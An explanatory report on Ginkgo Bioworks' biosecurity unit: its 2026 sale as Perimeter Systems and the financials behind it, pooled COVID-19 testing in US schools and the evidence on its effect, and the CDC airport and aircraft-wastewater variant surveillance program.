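# Ginkgo's biosecurity business and its leaders, from Concentric to Perimeter Systems

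## The business, its owners and its leaders

Perimeter Systems is a private American company that looks for dangerous pathogens in samples from travelers, aircraft, hospitals and sewage, and sells the results to governments and other customers. Its founder, Matt McKnight, is its chief executive. Until April 3, 2026, it was the biosecurity unit of Ginkgo Bioworks, a listed biotechnology company in Boston. Ginkgo started the unit during the COVID-19 pandemic and kept about a fifth of the equity when the unit became independent. Biosecurity means protection against harmful biological agents, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. Most of the unit's early revenue came from COVID-19 testing in schools. Its best-known work since then is a monitoring program at US airports for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency and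 one of Perimeter's main customers.

Ginkgo's original business is cell engineering. For example, a customer might pay Ginkgo to design and test changes to a microbe's DNA so that it makes a fragrance ingredient or a drug. More recently, Ginkgo has begun building robotic laboratories for other organizations. Both kinds of work involve handling very large numbers of biological samples, as does mass testing for a virus. When the pandemic reached the United States in 2020, the country did not have enough testing capacity, and Ginkgo had experience with laboratory work on that scale. Testing also brought in money quickly, while many of Ginkgo's cell engineering contracts deferred part of its compensation to later milestone payments, royalties or shares in the customer.

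### How the monitoring works

The business relies on a few laboratory methods. A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test repeatedly copies one chosen stretch of genetic material. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one copy into about a billion, enough for a machine to detect. If the stretch belongs to the coronavirus and the copies appear, the virus was in the sample. The test is cheap and sensitive, but it detects only the pathogens its designers chose in advance.

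Genomic sequencing reads a pathogen's genetic code. Viruses pick up small changes in that code as they spread, and a variant is a version with its own recognizable set of changes, some of which may help it spread faster or get past existing immunity. A PCR test can show that a traveler has COVID-19, and sequencing shows which variant it is. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. It costs more, because most of what it reads comes from harmless microbes or from people.

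Wastewater monitoring applies these methods to sewage. Infected people shed traces of many pathogens when they use a toilet, often even if they feel well and never see a doctor. One sample can therefore cover an aircraft, a building or a city without anyone volunteering for a test. It cannot identify who is infected, and it gives only a rough idea of how many people are.

### From Concentric to Perimeter

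Ginkgo first ran the unit as Concentric by Ginkgo, the brand under which it sold pandemic testing. The unit was renamed Ginkgo Biosecurity in April 2024. It said it had been working for four years by then, which puts its start in 2020. Ginkgo Biosecurity (2024) gave two main reasons for the change. It wanted to tie the work more closely to the parent company's laboratories, software and collection of genetic designs, and to expand beyond early detection and genomic surveillance into outbreak response and the development of countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. McKnight, then the unit's general manager, said the renaming was "not a cosmetic change".

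Ginkgo's accounts show little sign of the second ambition. The unit's own research and development spending was $1.6 million in 2023, $0.8 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025. The cell engineering division may have paid for any work on countermeasures, but by early 2026 Ginkgo was describing the biosecurity segment as a provider of "biomonitoring and bioinformatics support services", sold as two products, Canopy and Horizon. The first reason did not last long either, as Ginkgo agreed to part with the unit less than two years after renaming it to stress its place inside the company.

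### The 2026 sale

On February 26, 2026, Ginkgo signed a stock purchase agreement with a new company, Tower Biosecurity, Inc. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed American companies must file after major events, gives the main terms. Ginkgo would transfer to Tower all the equity of its subsidiary Ginkgo Biosecurity, LLC, which held substantially all of the biosecurity operations. In return, Tower would issue common stock to Ginkgo equal to about 20% of Tower's equity on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that could be issued later, such as those behind stock options.

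The deal closed on April 3. By then the buyer had a second name, and Ginkgo Bioworks' *Form 8-K* (2026) of April 7 refers to it as Tower Biosecurity, "also known as Perimeter Systems, Inc." The same day, Perimeter Systems (2026) announced its launch, with $60 million in growth capital. Kanders & Company, the private investment firm of Warren Kanders, led the investment. Kanders made his name in body armor and police equipment, first with Armor Holdings and later with Cadre Holdings. SCS Financial, Goldcrest Capital, Four Cities Capital and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) also invested. SAIF is an early-stage venture fund that Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, set up in 2025 to back companies working on AI safety. Its investment fits Perimeter's sales pitch, which lists the convergence of AI and biotechnology first among the reasons biological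 risk is growing.

Ginkgo described the deal as a sale to a consortium of investors, while Crowell & Moring (2026), the law firm that advised Kanders & Company, wrote that Kanders "acquired" the business. Neither Ginkgo nor Perimeter has broken down the $60 million by investor in its announcements.

Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's co-founder and chief executive, explained the sale in the company's results for 2025. "There is rising interest in defense tech in private capital markets," he said, adding that the unit could grow faster with new investors than inside Ginkgo. Ginkgo would share in any gains as a shareholder and could spend its own cash on robotic laboratories. According to a later shareholder letter from Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), Perimeter got $60 million of new money, and Ginkgo kept its own for what it calls the autonomous lab. Ginkgo had good reason to save cash, since it used up $171 million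 in 2025 and ended the year with $423 million in cash and securities. The sale also removed the biosecurity unit's operating loss, which was about $19 million that year and far from Ginkgo's largest cost.

Ginkgo Bioworks' *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the first three months of the year, also shows that Ginkgo held about 44% of Perimeter's outstanding common stock at closing. This is consistent with Ginkgo's 20% share of the fully diluted equity only if common stock made up less than half of that equity (20 divided by 44 is about 45%). The rest must be other instruments, most likely preferred stock for the new investors and options for employees. Preferred shareholders usually get their money back first if a company does badly, so Ginkgo's 20% share is probably worth less than 20% of the equity's total value.

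The closest figure to a valuation is in the second-quarter results of Ginkgo Bioworks (2026). At the end of June, Ginkgo's balance sheet had a new line for equity method investments, which stood at $7.6 million after a loss of $4.7 million. Under the equity method, an owner with significant influence over a company records its share of that company's profits and losses. Ginkgo did not name Perimeter on this line in its results release, but it had said it would account for the stake this way, and it carried its older equity method holdings at zero. If the whole line is Perimeter, the stake started at about $12.3 million and lost more than a third of its book value within three months. That loss reflects Perimeter's results rather than a lower offer for its shares. Ginkgo also booked $10.6 million of income from discontinued operations in the quarter, without breaking it down. A gain on the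 sale would account for much of this income, since Ginkgo had carried the assets it gave up at only $3.2 million.

Those assets are small for a business that describes itself as infrastructure. Nearly all of the $3.2 million was intangible, and property and equipment came to about $300,000. When Perimeter opened, it still relied on Ginkgo, its former parent, for much of its physical and administrative base. Under a transition agreement, Ginkgo supplies information technology, some scientific services, human resources and accounting, and expects to finish within twelve months of the closing. A second agreement lets Perimeter use several Ginkgo facilities for at least a year.

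### Revenue and margins

The investors bought a business that had shrunk considerably. According to Ginkgo's annual results, biosecurity revenue was roughly $200 million in 2021 and peaked at more than $330 million in 2022, while schools were still testing on a large scale. The figures for the next three years come from Ginkgo's February 2026 results release (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026), and the margins for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from its revenue and cost lines.

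| Year | Biosecurity revenue | Gross margin | Segment operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $107.9 million | 50% | $3.2 million |
| 2024 | $53.1 million | 27% | $30.6 million |
| 2025 | $37.4 million | 23% or 16% | $18.9 million |

The end of pandemic sales explains part of the fall. The unit sold $28.9 million of COVID-19 test and sample collection kits in 2023, at a high margin, and none in 2024. But service revenue also fell, from $79.0 million in 2023 to $53.1 million in 2024 and $37.4 million in 2025. The end of kit sales cannot explain the 2025 drop, because the unit had already sold none the year before. Service revenue also fell somewhat more than the company expected, since Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo provides an update on its restructuring* (2025) had forecast at least $40 million for the year in August 2025.

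Ginkgo published two cost figures for the same 2025 revenue, which give two gross margins. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Ginkgo stated a margin of 23%, which matches the $28.9 million cost in its segment accounts. Those accounts leave out employees' stock compensation, depreciation and some other items. The company-wide income statement has a cost of $31.5 million, which gives a margin of about 16%. Both margins are legitimate, but the lower one is closer to reflecting the full cost of the work. The two cost figures are identical for 2023 and 2024, so the margins for those years may not have the exclusions that the 23% has. The decline in 2025 was therefore probably steeper than a comparison using the 23% suggests.

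Revenue fell to $6.2 million in the first three months of 2026, the unit's last quarter under Ginkgo, from $10.1 million a year earlier, and the unit lost $6.5 million. At that rate, the $60 million in new capital would cover more than two years of losses if the company spent nothing on expansion. The company still needs government contracts.

### McKnight and the other leaders

According to Perimeter, McKnight served as an officer in the US Marine Corps and then worked in business development at Palantir Technologies, a data analysis company with many military and intelligence customers. McKnight then spent seven years as president and chief operating officer of Decision Resources Group, which sells data and market analysis to drug and biotechnology companies. At Ginkgo, McKnight was chief commercial officer before creating the biosecurity unit and running it as general manager. Perimeter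 now calls McKnight its founder, which fits the unit's history, although Ginkgo paid for the unit's first six years.

McKnight's description of the product reflects that background. McKnight presents pathogen monitoring as a permanent part of national defense that should be funded as such, and talks more about data and intelligence than about medicine. The unit relied on other people for science and public health. Robert Morfino and Birgitte Simen worked on the airport program, and both co-wrote the 2022 paper in which Ginkgo staff and CDC scientists reported its early results. Mitch Wolfe, a physician, came to Ginkgo from the CDC, where he had been chief medical officer.

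Two other senior people left Ginkgo for government. Dylan George was a vice president at Ginkgo when the CDC chose him in August 2021 to help lead its new Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which models how epidemics are likely to develop. He began as its director of operations and later became its director. Renee Wegrzyn, a Ginkgo vice president who led innovation at Concentric and was the first author of the airport paper, became the first director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) in 2022. ARPA-H funds high-risk medical research and is modeled on DARPA, the military research agency where Wegrzyn had earlier managed programs. The Trump administration dismissed her in February 2025.

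Moves of this kind can help an agency that wants to build or buy a large testing or sequencing network, because few people have run one and know what can go wrong. But officials may favor a former employer, and a company may learn from a former official what an agency plans to buy and how it judges bids. These concerns are more serious for a business that depends on a few government customers. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials away from matters involving a former employer for at least a year, unless the agency gives permission, but they do little about friendships or habits of thought. In these two cases, the link to the unit's main contract is weak, because a different part of the CDC runs the airport program. Ginkgo listed ARPA-H among its new partners in the last quarter of 2025, but that was months after Wegrzyn had left, and the work was part of Ginkgo's research services,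 not its biosecurity business.

### What Perimeter sells now

Perimeter sells monitoring as a service. It collects samples or arranges their collection, sends them to a laboratory, sequences them and gives the customer an analysis. The company now markets this system as Biothreat Radar. At its launch, it claimed active programs across the US government and in more than ten countries, with collection at international airports, transit hubs, municipal wastewater systems and "conflict zones". It did not list the customers.

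Hospitals are a newer market for Perimeter Systems. On August 18, 2026, the company announced a joint program with Culturewell, a firm that checks hospital surfaces for germs, in *Perimeter and Culturewell® Launch Joint Offering to Prevent Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2026). Culturewell's staff sample surfaces room by room, and its laboratory measures the living germs on them, with results in as little as 18 hours. Perimeter collects wastewater from the building's plumbing and uses metagenomic sequencing to track pathogens and antibiotic-resistance genes at the level of a ward or a whole building. It then compares the findings with its feed of outbreak reports from around the world.

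Combining the two methods is sensible because each covers a weakness of the other. Sewage testing can show that a resistant germ is present in a ward but not which bed rail it is on, and surface samples can miss a germ that patients carry in the gut. The need is also real. The companies cite 2018 work by Cohen and colleagues for the claim that patients are up to six times more likely to pick up an infection if the previous occupant of the room had it. This is evidence that rooms affect the risk of infection, but not that the program prevents infections. The companies reported no trial of the combined service and named no hospital that had bought it. The attraction for Perimeter is partly financial, because hospitals could provide income outside government budgets if enough of them decide that an early warning is worth paying for.

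## COVID-19 testing in schools and communities

Concentric's main product during the pandemic was a weekly COVID-19 test for whole classrooms. When the company began planning it in the fall of 2020, many of the 51 million schoolchildren in the United States were still learning at home for some or all of the week. Infected children often have no symptoms, so schools that reopened wanted a way to find infections before they spread. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Testing Toolkit Webinar Series* (2021), McKnight estimated that American laboratories could run about 2.5 million PCR tests a day. Testing every child individually each week would have taken about three times that capacity. Testing 25 children with each shared test would have taken about two million tests a week, less than the laboratories could run in a day.

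### From swab to result

Once a week, each child in a class wiped a short swab around the inside of both nostrils and dropped it into a shared tube. Each tube held 5 to 25 swabs, and collection took about eight minutes per class. A courier took the tubes to a laboratory, which ran one PCR test on each tube and reported the result through Concentric's software. The laboratory received a tube number and a classroom number but no names. Adams (2021), in *Lessons from Ginkgo Bioworks and Concentric by Ginkgo*, adds that each school's administration decided who could see the results.

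A positive result meant that someone in the class probably had the virus, but it didn't show who. The school or state chose what to do next. Some schools sent the whole class home for as long as local rules required. Massachusetts gave everyone in the pool a rapid antigen test, which detects viral proteins within minutes but misses more infections than PCR. Baltimore offered individual PCR tests at school the next day, which were more accurate but slower and could be expensive. According to *Ginkgo*, a guide for Massachusetts schools, rapid tests came free with the state program, while an individual PCR test through the company cost about $80.

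Concentric supplied the kits, training and software, sent reports to government, and helped schools collect parents' consent, but left most of the laboratory work to others. In its first pilots, the company shipped samples from the Northwest to Boston through snowstorms, and the results came back too late. Ginkgo then used its own laboratory to check whether other laboratories could run the pooled test, and had approved more than 40 by March 2021. Northeastern University ran tests for Massachusetts schools while Ginkgo handled the logistics (Northeastern University, 2021). *COVID-19 testing at K-12 schools across Pennsylvania* (Shah, 2023) reports that Ginkgo used six laboratories and four staffing companies there, and that results took about 30 hours on average. Using several laboratories also gave Concentric a backup if one kind of test ran short.

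The list price was $150 a tube, including materials, shipping and laboratory work. That is $6 a child if the tube is full.

### Why pooling saves tests

Suppose a laboratory tests people in pools of n and then retests everyone in a positive pool individually. If each person has a probability p of being infected, the expected number of tests per person is:

1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n

The first term is each person's share of the pooled test. One person is uninfected with probability 1 − p, so all n are uninfected with probability (1 − p)^n. Otherwise, the pool is positive and each member needs one more test.

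| Share of people infected | Pools of 5 | Pools of 10 | Pools of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Pools of ten need about a fifth as many tests as individual testing when 1% of people are infected, and half as many when 5% are. Pools of 25 save little at 5%, because most contain at least one infected person. The Broad Institute, a research center that also ran pooled tests for Massachusetts schools, advised pooling only where few positives were likely. Concentric's early programs met that condition. In March 2021, McKnight said about 1.15% of pools were positive, which would mean roughly 0.11 tests per child in pools of ten.

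The formula assumes that infections are independent and that the test is always accurate. In practice, classmates infect each other, which makes pooling slightly more efficient because two infected children in the same class produce only one positive pool. But pooling also dilutes the samples. If the virus from one swab ends up in ten times as much fluid, PCR needs three or four more rounds of copying to produce the same signal, and a weak infection may go undetected. Concentric by Ginkgo (2021) told parents that its pooled test had caught 96% of the positives found by an authorized PCR test, with no false positives. Those figures came from the company's own validation, but Mendoza, Bi and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of a pooled surveillance testing program for asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, also found no significant loss of sensitivity in pools of up to 24 saliva samples.

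Delay was probably a bigger problem than dilution. Portland Public Schools in Maine, which used Concentric, told families to expect pooled results in about 48 hours, followed by a rapid test for each member of a positive pool. An infected child could spend those two days in class, and a child infected just after the weekly swab could go almost a week before being swabbed again.

### Federal money and state contracts

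Concentric had designed the service to be cheap, but in March 2021 the federal government offered to pay for it. In *Biden Administration to Invest More Than $12 Billion to Expand COVID-19 Testing*, the federal health department (HHS) announced $10 billion from that month's pandemic relief law for screening in schools. WITF (2021) reported that states' shares ranged from $17 million for Wyoming to nearly $888 million for California. States could use the money to hire a testing company at no charge to schools.

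By April 2021, Concentric was working with more than 800 schools in over 15 states, according to Spaces4Learning's *Rapid Dx Laboratory, Ginkgo Bioworks Partner to Offer Pooled COVID Testing* (2021). Concentric by Ginkgo's *K-12 COVID testing* (2021), a sales presentation to New York counties that August, listed statewide programs in Massachusetts, Arizona, New Hampshire and Maine. It also listed work in Baltimore and Montgomery County, Maryland, and pilots in Los Angeles. North Carolina had just chosen Concentric and a competitor, MAKO Medical, to serve its schools, according to the state health department (NCDHHS, 2021). Concentric had also tested in nursing homes.

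Many of the contract values were estimates or ceilings, so they are a poor guide to how much testing took place. Maine DHHS (2021) set aside $2 million for four months of Concentric's services. In New Hampshire, Ginkgo and three other providers shared a $20 million limit, which New Hampshire DHHS (2022) later asked to raise to $25 million. Pennsylvania's award was $87 million for one school year, according to AP's *Pennsylvania Announces Weekly COVID Testing For Schools, Educators*. Concentric lost an important customer in summer 2021, when Massachusetts DESE (2021), the state's education department, gave the 2021–22 program to a single provider, CIC Health, after competitive bidding.

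In June 2022, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Concentric by Ginkgo crosses 10 million samples tested* (2022) announced the unit's largest total. The figure counts individual samples, so a full classroom tube adds 25 even though the laboratory runs only one test on it. It includes samples from airports and community organizations, and it counts a child again with each weekly sample. The number of children tested was therefore much lower than 10 million.

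### Low uptake

In Pennsylvania and Missouri, where the record is most detailed, most schools turned down the free service. Only 396 of Pennsylvania's more than 5,000 schools had signed up by the end of September 2021, according to *Many Pa. school districts are passing up free coronavirus testing* (Martines, 2021). By mid-February 2022, 750 had enrolled and about half of those were testing, according to Spotlight PA's *As virus surged, few Pa. schools signed up for free COVID-19 testing*. Ginkgo had billed the state $8.2 million of a possible $87 million.

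The main complaint was the extra work. In Charleroi, a district of about 1,400 students south of Pittsburgh, two full-time nurses were already tracing contacts and calling parents on top of their usual duties, and the superintendent did not want to add testing. Concentric had tried to avoid turning schools into clinics, and children could swab themselves, but someone still had to collect consent forms, supervise the swabbing and deal with positive pools. Ginkgo could send staff, but some districts still worried about the logistics. Pennsylvania's acting health secretary, Keara Klinepeter, blamed the schools and asked "why they're not doing their part to protect kids and teachers." Some participating districts were satisfied. Mt. Lebanon, near Pittsburgh, said 15 weeks of pooled testing had helped it find infected people without symptoms.

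Missouri's program began on the day many students returned to class in August 2021, by which time districts had made other plans. KSMU's *Missouri spent $16 million on a COVID testing program for schools* (2022) reported that 25 of more than 500 districts joined. Ginkgo received $16.67 million, compared with the $77 million the state had first estimated for about five months. Another 147 districts took state money to run their own testing under direct contracts. Ginkgo replied it had designed the program with the state to make testing widely available at no cost to schools. The state health department said support for school testing had generally declined.

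Missouri paid Ginkgo about $227 for each of the 73,440 swabs tested. That figure is not comparable with the $6 list price because it also covers staff, training and administration. Few schools used the statewide service and shared those costs, which raised the cost per swab.

Schools also used pooling less than Concentric had planned. In Missouri, Ginkgo ran 25,384 tests, or one for about every three swabs, and more than two thirds of them were on individuals. The ratio was similar in Pennsylvania, where Shah, who managed the state's testing program, counts nearly 250,000 students and staff screened with more than 80,000 tests over two years. The 250,000 is probably the number of samples rather than of different people, because Shah also gives a positive rate of 6% per test and about 2% per person, which fits about three people per test. If so, there were only enough samples to test about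 7,000 people every week for one school year.

Missouri let its contract with Ginkgo end in June 2022, citing the limited scope of the funding and changes in how schools handled the virus. It told schools to hand out home tests instead. Pennsylvania continued for another year, with 638 schools enrolled, but it too moved toward home testing and distributed more than a million rapid tests through Ginkgo. Demand for classroom testing had weakened before the federal money ran out. Ginkgo Bioworks attributed a steep fall in its 2023 revenue to the move away from school testing.

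### Did school screening reduce infections?

The figures from Concentric's programs cannot show whether testing reduced infections. Shah's account describes how many schools enrolled, how many tests they used and how fast results arrived, but it does not compare their infections with those in similar schools that did not test. It also lists Concentric among its contributors. Better evidence comes from programs run by others.

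The closest comparison is the Massachusetts program after CIC Health took over. *Impacts of testing and immunity acquired through vaccination and infection* (Branch-Elliman, Ertem and colleagues, 2024) matched 451 schools that began weekly pooled testing in September 2021 with 451 similar schools that had not. It followed both groups for 12 weeks and compared infections among students exposed to a case in class. If pooled testing found infected children early, fewer of their classmates should have caught the virus.

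The study found a small reduction in elementary, middle and mixed-grade schools, but no clear effect in high schools. The paper describes the largest effect as a 3% reduction, which can hardly mean three percentage points, because only 0.61% of tests on exposed students were positive that fall. Schools chose whether to test, and the two groups still differed after matching. For example, 27% of students in the testing schools were Hispanic, against 18% in the others. At least one author also worked for CIC Health. The study therefore supports a modest benefit but does not establish its size. The paper also notes that schools ran a great many negative tests for each case they prevented.

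*Results of WICOVIR Gargle Pool PCR Testing in German Schools* reports that the project tested more than 100,000 gargle samples in 7,896 pools and found 19 infections. Pooling reduced laboratory work by over 90%, but the schools still collected more than 5,000 samples for each infection found.

A much more intensive program in Austria seems to have had a larger effect. In early 2021, students had to take a rapid antigen test one to three times a week to attend school, and almost 99% took part. *Impact of in-school antigen testing* (Zurl, Bernar and colleagues, 2026) used separate PCR surveys to check how many students were infected. The surveys found 92 infections among about 13,900 participants the previous fall and 16 among about 7,500 after testing began. After adjusting for local infection levels, the odds of infection were about 70% lower. Masks became mandatory at the same time, and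 secondary schools split their classes, so the drop cannot be attributed to testing alone. But the odds also fell by more than half in primary schools, which kept full classes.

Austria's participation rate may matter as much as its testing method. In Massachusetts, about 59% of students at participating schools consented to testing. Voluntary weekly screening at six special schools in St. Louis County drew only 13% of eligible students, according to *SARS-CoV-2 screening testing in schools for children with intellectual and developmental disabilities*. Screening at that rate misses most infected students, however accurate the test.

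The evidence on attendance is mostly about test-to-stay, in which exposed students take daily rapid tests instead of staying home, rather than pooled screening. Branch-Elliman and colleagues estimate that test-to-stay saved at least 750,000 school days in Massachusetts, but that figure depends on how many students would otherwise have had to quarantine. A trial summarized in the Cochrane review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* found similar infection rates with daily testing and with isolation. Absences were 20% lower with testing, but the uncertainty ranged from a 46% reduction to a 19% increase.

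### What the business kept

Ginkgo lost most of its school customers but kept the methods it had developed for supplying collection kits to many sites and connecting local laboratories to one data system. In June 2022, it said it would use its laboratory partners to test for monkeypox and other pathogens, and it was trying out air and wastewater monitoring. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Biosecurity Services* later offered training and logistics to laboratories as a separate service.

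Partner laboratories could also send positive classroom pools for sequencing, and by June 2022 Concentric had sequenced more than 35,000 viral genomes from all its programs. Wegrzyn explained in 2021 that a pool could show which variant was present in an area without identifying the child who carried it. This anonymity was a drawback for schools, which still had to find the infected child, but a public health agency can track variants arriving in the country without knowing who carries them. Airports were a good place to collect samples for that purpose.

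## Pathogen monitoring at US airports

In early 2021, American health officials had no quick way to learn which coronavirus variants were arriving from abroad. Monitoring of travelers had long depended on universities and travel clinics, which saw people only after they fell ill and sought care. Early in the pandemic, nearly half of infected people had no symptoms, and later, many who did have symptoms used home tests, which leave no sample for a laboratory to sequence. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025), in *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program*, write that the CDC wanted an early picture of the variants entering the country and did not intend to identify cases or trace contacts. It preferred voluntary sampling inside airports that would yield sequences quickly.

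Sampling at airports requires access to restricted areas, staff with security clearance and a way to approach passengers without slowing the airport. XWELL, then called XpresSpa Group, already worked under those conditions. Under the name XpresCheck, it had switched from offering massages and manicures to testing departing passengers for COVID-19. In the new program, XWELL recruited volunteers and collected samples, and Ginkgo handled testing and sequencing. The CDC directed the work and owns the samples and raw data, according to its procurement notice *Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance Program*. The pilot began on September 29, 2021, at Newark, San Francisco and New York's John F. Kennedy (JFK) airport.

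### From the arrivals hall to the laboratory

Each volunteer takes two swabs from their own nose and fills in a short, anonymous survey about recent travel, vaccination and past infection. One swab goes into a pool with swabs from up to nine other travelers, and the second stays separate. A laboratory runs a PCR test on the pool. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests the second swab from each traveler in the pool and sequences the positive ones.

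In 2023, the laboratory also sequenced the positive pool itself, as *Early Identification of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.86 Variant* (Bart, Rothstein and colleagues, 2023) describes. This gave a first result while the individual tests were still running. But a pool can contain virus from two people who have been in different countries. The second swab links a genome to one traveler's survey answers and itinerary. Some positive samples then go to CDC laboratories, which try to grow the virus and test how well antibodies and drugs work against it.

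Friedman and colleagues give a turnaround of 24 to 48 hours for PCR and ten days for sequences. Heather Reese, who leads the program at the CDC, told the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO, 2026) that sequences take about a week and a half, and usually under two weeks.

### Wastewater and air

After an international flight lands, a truck empties the aircraft's toilets through a hose. The partners designed a device that fits between the hose and the aircraft and collects about a liter of the waste. The laboratory uses magnetic particles to concentrate any virus in the sample, runs a PCR test and sequences the positive samples. Because one tank can hold virus from several passengers, software separates the mixture into variants.

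Ginkgo and the CDC tested aircraft wastewater at JFK in August and September 2022, on flights from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and France. *Aircraft Wastewater Surveillance for Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Morfino, Bart and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team sampled 88 flights and tested 80 of the samples. They found the virus in 65, or 81%. Only 25 samples, less than a third of those tested, produced usable genomes. Of the 27 genomes in them, 25 belonged to BA.5, the variant that then made up about 90% of published sequences from Western Europe. The results therefore matched the known mix of variants fairly well. Since European laboratories were already publishing their own sequences, the trial could not show whether wastewater would reveal a variant that nobody had reported.

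Sampling an aircraft's wastewater added about three minutes to its servicing and didn't require recruiting passengers. The result also points to the country the flight left from, although some passengers will have started their journey elsewhere. The method is weaker on short flights, when people use the toilet less, and traces from an earlier flight can stay in the tank. The program also samples waste at triturators, the stations where trucks deposit waste from many aircraft. One automated sampler there can cover a whole day's arrivals, but its results can't be traced to a single flight.

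The partners have also tested air in crowded parts of four airports. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 98.3% of air samples from October 2023 to August 2024 contained the coronavirus. A test that is almost always positive is little help in telling whether infections are rising, and the coronavirus measurements from air, wastewater, swabs and national data did not correlate significantly. Influenza A, which appeared in 17.2% of air samples, was more informative. Its rate followed the rate in travelers' swabs (a correlation of 0.73) and national clinical data even more closely (0.86). Airport air may therefore reflect the American flu season at least as much as the flu that passengers bring in.

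### Growth since the pilot

The program grew most in 2023, when the CDC increased its coverage of flights from China and nearby hubs after China ended its zero-COVID policy. The figures below come from Friedman and colleagues and count JFK's two terminals as one airport.

| Period | Airports | Volunteers in a median week | Wastewater samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 29–Nov. 27, 2021 | 3 | 535 | 0 |
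| Nov. 28–Dec. 31, 2021 | 4 | 1,434 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1,217 | 89 |
| 2023 | 8 | 6,320 | 417 |
| Jan.–Aug. 2024 | 8 | 7,249 | 783 |

By August 2024, the program had tested more than 600,000 travelers and 1,200 wastewater samples. On January 30, 2026, CDC (2026) announced that the program had passed one million volunteers and 2,600 aircraft wastewater samples. It added roughly 400,000 volunteers in those 17 months, or about 5,400 a week, so recruitment has probably slowed since early 2024.

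The list of pathogens has also grown since the pilot, which covered only the coronavirus. In the winter of 2023–24, the partners tried testing for more than 30 viruses, bacteria and signs of antimicrobial resistance at four of the seven airports then in the program, according to Passenger Terminal Today. In 2024, they added a wastewater sequencing panel that covers up to 66 viruses. Routine testing appears to be narrower. In April 2026, Reese named the coronavirus, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus, among the targets, and said that samples positive for COVID-19 or flu are then sequenced.

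The number of airports in the program today is unclear. Friedman and colleagues put the total at ten, which is correct only if JFK's terminals are counted separately and Atlanta, which had dropped out by 2024, is included. Ginkgo Bioworks' *CDC Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance Program Expands to Miami and Chicago* announced nine locations for 2024, but Friedman and colleagues do not list Chicago for that year. The best-documented figure is therefore eight airports in August 2024: Boston, Newark, Washington Dulles, JFK, Los Angeles, Miami, Seattle and San Francisco. XWELL reports new collection sites in 2026 without naming them. The program is still running, and CDC's *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data* (2025), which is updated weekly, carried new data in late October 2026.

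### What the program found, and how early

Omicron emerged during the pilot, and within days the CDC had added Atlanta and widened the range of flights. *The Impact of Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance on SARS-CoV-2 Variant Detection* (Appiah, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers the next five months, with 28,656 adult volunteers on flights from 16 countries. The virus appeared in 19% of the pools, which averaged about 11 people each, suggesting that roughly 2% of the travelers were infected. The program reported the Omicron sublineage BA.2 seven days before anyone else in the United States, and BA.3 43 days before anyone else in North America.

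Friedman and colleagues later wrote that the pilot detected both sublineages six weeks before they "were reported globally." The earlier account supports a six-week lead only for BA.3, and only within North America. BA.3 circulated briefly and never became a major variant, so the seven-day lead on BA.2 is a more useful guide to what the pilot achieved.

The next well-known detection was of BA.2.86, a variant with more than 30 changes in its spike protein, the part of the virus that most antibodies target. Laboratories in Denmark and Israel identified it on August 13 and 14, 2023. A traveler returning from Japan had already given a sample at Dulles on August 10. Sequencing found the variant in that traveler's pool of ten on August 17, and the second swab confirmed it on August 20. Bart and colleagues count the traveler's sequence as the second published BA.2.86 sequence in the United States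 and the seventh in the world.

Seventeen days before Japan published its own sequence of BA.2.86, the airport program showed that the variant had probably reached the country, though the program did not discover the variant. This early detection mattered because laboratories worldwide were publishing 95% fewer coronavirus sequences than in January 2022. JN.1, a descendant of BA.2.86, later replaced the leading variants in the United States.

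The program had its longest lead over American hospitals and clinics with BA.3.2, a distant descendant of BA.3. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma et al., 2026) dates the first US detection to June 27, 2025, in a traveler from the Netherlands who volunteered for testing at San Francisco's airport. The variant was first detected in city wastewater on November 11, in Rhode Island. The CDC learned of the first American patient on January 5, 2026, more than six months after the airport sample. Volunteers returning from Japan and Kenya also carried the variant, although neither country had reported it by February.

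Part of that lead comes from weak monitoring elsewhere. Between December 2025 and early February 2026, the national program had only 2,579 sequences from patients, five of them BA.3.2. Shakya and colleagues attribute the small number of patient detections to a decline in sequencing since 2023. Over the same months, wastewater systems on the ground found the variant in 25 states. The airport program had a clear advantage early on, when a few travelers were bringing the variant in. Once it was spreading inside the country, city sewage was far more informative. By February 11, it had yielded 132 positive samples, compared with three from aircraft and four from volunteers.

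### How good is the early warning?

California ran its own program at San Francisco airport from June to November 2021, overlapping with the CDC's pilot. Staff gave travelers free tests to use at home and asked those who tested positive to mail another sample to a laboratory. In October, they switched to a single mailed test. *A Pilot Surveillance Program to Identify Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants in International Travelers* (Foote, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19,008 people enrolled, about 2.1% of arriving international passengers. Of these, 5,038 returned a result, and 33 were positive. The state obtained ten sequences, all of them Delta, which was already the dominant variant.

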